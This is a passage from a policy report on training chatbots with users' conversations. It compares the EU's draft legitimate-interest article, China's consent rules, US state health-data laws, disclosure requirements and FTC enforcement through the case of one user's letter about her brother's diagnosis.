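No company appears to have published a comparison of the same chatbot trained with and without consumers' conversations. Meta's test comes closest, because its three versions differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. But all three, including the one that ignored hearts, had trained on requests taken partly from real users, so the test shows only how much hearts add. The InstructGPT comparisons changed several things at once, and Cursor compared its new models with its old ones.

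A company could run the experiment by post-training one base model three times, with the same budget for computing and paid labour each time. One version would train on consumers' conversations collected by default, another on volunteers' conversations, and the third on paid and synthetic examples. The company would then assign users to the versions at random and have people compare the replies without knowing which version produced them. To avoid rewarding flattery, it should check factual accuracy separately. It should also report results for unusual requests like Ruth's, which volunteers' conversations are least likely to include.

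The test need not be large. Suppose people would prefer the version trained on consumers' conversations 51 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small a lead at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about

(2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 19,600

comparisons. Each version would also be fairly cheap to train. Meta's team needed 256 specialised chips for one to two days to put a model with 70 billion weights through a round of reinforcement learning. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that comes to at most about $37,000. The largest current models would cost much more, but a company could run the test on a smaller one.

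The harder problem is making the comparison fair, because a company that wants to keep training on users' conversations by default has little reason to make the alternatives as good as possible. An outside auditor could set the budgets and choose the test requests in advance. The company could keep the conversations on its own systems and publish only how often people preferred each version.

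## The policy options before regulators

No company has published an experiment showing how much consumers' conversations improve a model, and lawmakers are making rules without that evidence. EU governments want to confirm that companies may train on conversations without asking users for consent, China requires some chatbot providers to ask, and American states mostly add disclosure rules or protect particular kinds of data. Several countries combine these approaches. Which rules apply to Ruth's letter depends on where she lives and sometimes on what kind of chatbot she used.

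### Writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR

European regulators already accept that a company may rely on legitimate interests for training if it passes their three-step test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR through a new Article 88c, part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps and provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

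The Commission's article would give Ruth a new, unconditional right to object. Under Article 21 she has to give reasons, and OpenAI can sometimes refuse. Martin could use the new right too, if he learned that OpenAI had his diagnosis.

The drafting drew criticism even from people who want simpler rules. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects to the ambiguous words "where appropriate", the undefined term "operation" of AI, and the room left for member states to bring back a consent requirement. "Operation" covers ChatGPT drafting Ruth's letter, and arguably also saving a note about her brother or picking an advert for her.

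#### How the Council changed its mind

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first opposed the article in its draft of 15 April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EU's data protection bodies had supported it in February on condition that it came with safeguards. Reports on the next draft, dated 21 May, seem to conflict. In *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, Tar and Newman (2026) describe new language suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interests. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the same legal basis among the deletions. Both can be right, because much of the deleted material moved into recitals, the non-binding explanatory passages that guide the interpretation of an EU law.

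Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the article back as Article 88bis. The first leaked version had fewer safeguards than the Commission's. Europe's teaching unions complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (ETUCE, 2026) that it had dropped the exclusion for children and the protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. By early October the draft again included a right to object, though only the existing one in Article 21. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that several governments had lobbied for it. Spain still wanted companies to justify using real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

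The governments agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms, and published it the next day as document ST 14756/26. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Germany seems to have voted no for reasons other than AI, since Rudl reports that it wanted an impact assessment and looser rules on cookie banners. On AI, it had asked for more freedom for companies. noyb's *KI* (2026) says the German government wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction from AI companies.

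Ministers defended the package on economic grounds. Ireland's Thomas Byrne said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted by White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). There is also a legal argument for the AI article. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that providers often rely on legitimate interests already, and that the article would settle the legal dispute over this practice.

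#### Does the balancing test survive?

noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation" and says it would make using personal data in the context of AI automatically lawful, because the law would assume that companies' interests prevail. Cornelißen reads the text differently. Because Article 88bis refers to the GDPR's existing clause on legitimate interests, the balancing test that belongs to that clause would still apply.

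If Cornelißen is right, Article 88bis confirms only that AI development is a legitimate interest, which companies could already show quite easily. They would still have to pass the other two steps of the test, and Ruth's letter would remain a hard case. noyb's fear would come true if courts treated the article as a sign that lawmakers had already done the balancing. The teaching unions have a similar concern, that the article would create a presumption that AI development is valuable to society. Adding a sentence to say that the article does not replace the balancing test in individual cases would remove most of the doubt.

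noyb also says the added reference to Article 21 is worthless, since that right would apply anyway. That is true when a company relies on legitimate interests. But Cornelißen reports that the Council's text guarantees the right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, whereas Article 21 does not currently reach processing based on a contract. Ruth could then apparently object even to a test that OpenAI classed as part of running its service. It is a small gain, and it comes without the unconditional right that the Commission offered.

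A third complaint, from noyb, is that the article would cover chats and posts that people wrote decades ago, and people who were never an AI company's customers. The companies' own promises to chatbot users would still matter. Anthropic, for example, left dormant chats out of training when it changed its terms, and the article would not release it from that commitment.

#### Martin's diagnosis and the contractors

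The Council's exception for health data would probably affect Ruth's family more than Article 88bis itself. On a strict reading of current law, OpenAI may not train on Martin's diagnosis without his explicit consent. The Council would allow residual sensitive data in training sets if the company had not gathered it on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

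OpenAI would then no longer break the law merely because Ruth's letter ended up in its training data. But as Cornelißen describes it, the duty to delete begins when the company finds the data, which could reward a company for not looking hard. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no label for illness, so it would not flag the mention of Huntington's disease in the letter. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring companies to search for health data before training.

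An earlier draft was better for chatbot users. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the exception in that draft would not have covered data collected through "prompts". It could have covered a stranger's illness mentioned on a scraped web page, but not an illness that Ruth typed into ChatGPT. The distinction makes sense, because a company that runs a chatbot knows people will confide in it and can ask them first. Cornelißen's account of the October text does not mention prompts. If the Council has dropped the exclusion, Parliament has good reason to ask for it back.

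The Council also wrote rules on pseudonymised data, meaning data with the names replaced. Such data would not count as personal for an outsider who cannot identify the person, but anyone handling it on another company's behalf would stay under the GDPR. This would make clear that OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily must follow the GDPR when they read Ruth's masked letter, even if they don't know who she is.

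#### What Parliament may do

None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission until then. A joint draft report by two of its committees in June 2026 largely preserved existing safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

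The two members leading the work disagree. Ströbele Romero reports that Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right EPP wants "a real deregulation agenda" and doubts that Europe will ever have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Salla would prefer European companies to use Europeans' data, and wants trade talks to ensure that American companies at least pay for it. noyb responds that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to benefit. noyb is probably right about conversations, because permission to use them is worth most to the company that already has the most users.

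Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reformed the country's version of the GDPR without adding a clause for AI. It lists interests, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, for which an organisation can skip the balancing test. Training is not on the list, so if Ruth lives in England, OpenAI still has to weigh her interests. The Act also confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research, which has looser rules on reuse, and an AI company might try to classify training as research. In April 2026 Japan's government approved a bill that would drop some consent requirements for data used only to produce statistics, a category meant to include AI development. The bill mainly concerns sharing data between organisations and collecting sensitive data that are already public, so private chats mostly fall outside it.

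### Requiring separate consent

China has gone furthest towards requiring companies to ask users before training on their conversations, though only for some chatbots. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services in December 2025, and the final version, issued jointly with other agencies, took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as AI companions. The draft banned providers from training on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Providers cannot bundle a request for separate consent into their general terms, as with specific consent under the GDPR.

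Martin's diagnosis is sensitive information under China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lists medical and health data. If Ruth had talked about him to a Chinese companion app, the provider would have needed separate consent before training on what she said. A tool that she used only to draft letters would probably fall outside the measures, because it offers no emotional relationship. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because people also confide in general assistants, and the same chatbot can both write formal letters and comfort its user.

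General chatbots in China follow an opt-out rule instead. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, providers that train on users' input must offer a way to switch this off and tell users about it prominently. If the switch is a menu option, users must be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks. ChatGPT's switch and Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would both meet this limit, but a limit on clicks achieves little when, as in the pop-up, the design favours one answer.

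The United States has no federal rule of this kind. The AI CONSENT Act, which Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced in March 2024, would have required online platforms to get people's express informed consent before training on their data. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue for at least $1,000 each if a company trained on their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. Training on the data of 10 million people without asking could then cost a company $10 billion, so few companies would risk relying on a default. The bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse if not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

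A state law already comes close for health data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent for collecting or otherwise processing health data beyond what a requested service needs. ChatGPT needs Ruth's diagnosis to write her letter, but a later training run isn't part of that service, so the company would need her consent. People can sue under the Act, which gives it more force than most American privacy laws. The main exception is for de-identified data, which a company cannot reasonably link to a person. OpenAI would say that its masked copy qualifies, and Ruth could reply that the remaining details still identify her.

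All these rules give Ruth a chance to refuse in advance, but none of them gives OpenAI a way to ask Martin.

### Barring some conversations from training and capping retention

Lawmakers can also ban companies from training on certain conversations, even if the user consents. Maryland comes closest to such a ban. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processed from April 2026, lets companies handle sensitive data only when strictly necessary to provide or maintain a product or service the consumer requested. Most other American states let companies handle such data if the consumer consents. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data outright.

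A company could get round this rule in two ways. It could argue that training maintains the service, or that the conversations aren't health data, because the definition covers personal data that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. OpenAI would say that it uses Ruth's letter to improve ChatGPT's tone, and that Martin's illness is irrelevant. A rule for chatbots would work better if it covered any conversation that reveals an identifiable person's health, regardless of why the company wants it.

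Utah passed a narrower law in 2025, covering mental health chatbots. Suppliers may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages, apart from listed exceptions, and may not use the messages to choose adverts. The law would protect someone discussing depression with a therapy app, but not Ruth, who used a general chatbot. It also does not stop suppliers from training their own models on users' messages.

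#### What a filter would cost

A ban on training with health conversations depends on software that can recognise them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of a million conversations contain health information, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of those but flags 5 per cent of the rest by mistake. It would remove 18,000 health conversations and 49,000 others, or 6.7 per cent of the total. The 933,000 conversations left for training would still include 2,000 health conversations.

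The company would lose little ordinary data but nearly all its examples of letters like Ruth's, and it would have to pay carers to write new ones. The 2,000 that got through the filter would need a second safeguard, such as masking. A ban therefore works best if the law judges a company by how well its filter performs. No company could obey a rule that treated every miss as a violation, and a rule that required only "reasonable measures" would let a company choose a weak filter.

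#### Children

The United States has the clearest limit on training AI with children's data. The FTC, the consumer protection agency, revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to others unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Companies must also publish a retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

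The rule protects children under 13, and only on services aimed at them or where the company knows their age, so it does not cover a 14-year-old who tells ChatGPT that her parents are separating. It also does not stop a company from training its own model on data it collected with a parent's general consent, since the separate consent concerns disclosure to others. Europe would not go further under the Council's draft. The teaching unions concede that the draft leaves in place the GDPR's balancing test, which gives children's interests special weight, but they consider the test too weak for school data because countries apply it differently and it has no safeguards specific to education.

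#### Time limits

No large jurisdiction appears to have set a fixed limit on how long a company may keep chatbot conversations. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, which leaves Anthropic free to argue for keeping conversations for five years and Google for three.

A fixed limit would be simple to check, but on its own it would not have helped Ruth. On the dates used earlier, OpenAI began training 19 days after she wrote the letter, so even a 30-day limit would have expired too late. The waiting period that European regulators suggest would have protected her, but it forces the company to hold the conversation for longer, so a sensible rule needs both a minimum and a maximum wait before training. If companies had to keep a conversation linked to the user's account for 60 days after the user wrote it, and could train on it only between days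 60 and 180, Ruth's objection on day 30 would have removed the letter in time. This would burden companies that learn from reactions within hours, as Cursor does, so lawmakers might reasonably exempt data that contain no personal details, such as a rejected line of code.

### Requiring plain disclosure

Disclosure rules let companies train on conversations but require them to say so. Since 1 January 2026, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI available to the public in California to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the data sets, whether they contain personal information, when the company collected them, and whether it cleaned or modified them. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and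 compelled speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

The law requires a high-level summary, so a company can comply by stating in one sentence that its data include information from users. Ruth would learn nothing about her letter beyond what she can already read on OpenAI's help pages. The law sets no penalty of its own, and enforcement would have to come through California's general law on unfair competition.

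The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary includes a section on user data, where providers must disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, including prompts, or on data from their other services. The requirement already applies to models released since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. These disclosures would settle some of the doubts King and colleagues had when they tried to work out from Amazon's notices whether the company trained on conversations.

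Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state in their privacy notice, where users are more likely to look, whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. A phrase like "to improve our services" is no longer enough. The statement does not have to explain how people can refuse or mention that humans may read their data.

South Korea's regulator addressed human review of chatbot conversations in 2024, more than two years before the reports about Project Lily. After examining OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, it found that people reviewed some users' questions and answers and that users were not told this clearly enough. It recommended that the companies notify users clearly and make deletion easier. This was only advice, but following it might have spared OpenAI a good deal of trouble.

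#### A standard label

A uniform privacy label would let people compare companies without reading six documents for each. Since 2009, American regulators have offered banks a standard privacy form. Its table lists the reasons for sharing customers' data and shows, for each reason, whether the bank shares and whether the customer can limit it. Banks that use the form correctly are protected against claims that their notice was inadequate, so thousands have adopted it.

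A chatbot version could have rows for training, testing, human review, memory and adverts, and a last row for what continues after an opt-out. For OpenAI, human review would be marked "yes", with a switch to limit it, and the last row would list feedback. Before she uploaded the clinic's letter, Ruth would have seen that a contractor might read it.

Experiments suggest that people understand standardised privacy labels better than ordinary policies. In 2010 Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues tested several formats on 764 people, who found information more accurately and quickly in standardised tables than in full text. But the participants had been asked to look for it, while most people who open a chatbot are not looking and may never see a label. Labels can also be wrong. Apple has required them in its app store since December 2020, and within weeks a Washington Post columnist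 found that some were false. An authority therefore needs to check them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on related problems, including chatbot memory and leaks of training data (Rijo, 2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*). It planned to adopt them in November 2026. The guidelines would advise governments but not bind companies.

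### Enforcing promises that companies have already made

Regulators can also act without any new law, because a company that breaks its own privacy promises may be deceiving its customers. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start training on people's data and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change of terms. The agency had applied the same principle in 2004, when it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data collected under the old one. The company settled and agreed not to do this again without customers' express consent.

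Anthropic's 2025 change of terms would probably pass this test, because the company announced the change and did not apply it to dormant chats. A company that had promised not to train on users' chats and then trained on its whole archive would be much more likely to fail.

#### Ordering a company to delete a model

The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company destroy what it built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models trained on users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar requirement on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data a diet app had collected from children.

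The FTC's case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, is the most similar to Project Lily. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used videos to train its algorithms without consent. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete the data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. OpenAI is in a better position than Ring was, because it masks the text, hides usernames, and disclosed human access on a help page before the press reports appeared. But in its complaint the FTC considered consent buried in terms of service insufficient, and that objection could apply to a help page too.

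Deleting a large chatbot model would be a far harsher penalty than deleting a face recognition tool, so a regulator might be reluctant to order it. If the company used conversations only in post-training, the regulator could instead order it to go back to the copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the later training without the conversations. This would cost much less than starting again. If the original model had meanwhile written synthetic training examples for its successors, the order would have to cover those as well.

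All these cases ended in settlements, so no court has ruled on whether the FTC can force a company to delete a model. The agency has also become less willing to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the White House had asked it to review past actions that burdened AI innovation. It is still interested in chatbots, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use information from conversations. It does not appear to have published its findings.

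#### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil showed that a regulator can quickly stop a company from training on personal data. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy there to allow training on people's public posts. On 2 July the data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The ANPD objected that Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using data that could include sensitive details, gave people poor notice, made it hard for them to object, and used children's data. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil.

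The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the form for objecting, accept objections from people without accounts, and leave out data from users under 18 while the authority continued its inquiry. Training then went ahead by default, so the ban improved the opt-out without replacing it, much as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT had done the year before. The provision for people without accounts is the most relevant to Martin, but he could use it only if he knew that somebody had written about him.

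Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, ran apps that analysed people's KakaoTalk messages and offered relationship advice. It used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. Iruda soon began to repeat what looked like real names and addresses. The company argued that users had agreed by logging in, because its privacy policy included the phrase "new service development". In April 2021 the regulator rejected this argument and fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,000. It held that users could not have expected that phrase to cover using their private messages to develop a chatbot. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each.

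Companies still use language close to "new service development". Under the Korean reasoning, a vague purpose does not authorise training on intimate messages, even if the user accepted the terms. OpenAI is in a stronger position than Scatter Lab was because it explicitly mentions training beside its switch. Its position would be weaker for a use that this wording does not mention, such as designing a product for carers.

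Enforcing promises would probably change nothing for Ruth's letter, because OpenAI's terms allowed its use. She would have a claim if OpenAI trained on conversations she had after opting out, and a regulator could demand the company records that would prove it.

### The options compared

The table shows how the most advanced example of each approach would apply to the letter if that law covered Ruth. Her actual protection today depends on what her own country has adopted.

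| Option | Leading example and its status in December 2026 | Ruth's letter | Martin's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI in the GDPR | Article 88bis; EU governments agreed it on 21 October, Parliament has not settled its position | OpenAI could train without asking; she could object, giving reasons | Tolerated if incidental; OpenAI must delete it if found |
| Separate consent | China's measures on human-like AI, in force since 15 July, for emotionally interactive services; a US Senate bill has stalled | A companion app must ask; a letter-writing tool probably need not | Needs his consent, which nobody can easily obtain |
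| Ban on training with sensitive data | Maryland's privacy law, in force, with room for dispute about training | Out of training if the law treats it as health data | Protected without his having to act, if the filter works |
| Limits on children's data | Revised US children's privacy rule; compliance due since April | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed limits on retention | None found for chatbot conversations | Helps only if combined with a waiting period | Same as for Ruth |
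| Plain disclosure | California's AB 2013 and the EU's training summaries, in force; Connecticut's notice rule, since July | She might have used a temporary chat or left out the clinic's letter | Protected only if Ruth acts on what she reads |
| Enforcement of promises | FTC orders and Brazil's 2024 suspension of Meta's training, lifted after two months | No effect, because OpenAI's terms allowed the use | A form for people without accounts, where a regulator insists on one |
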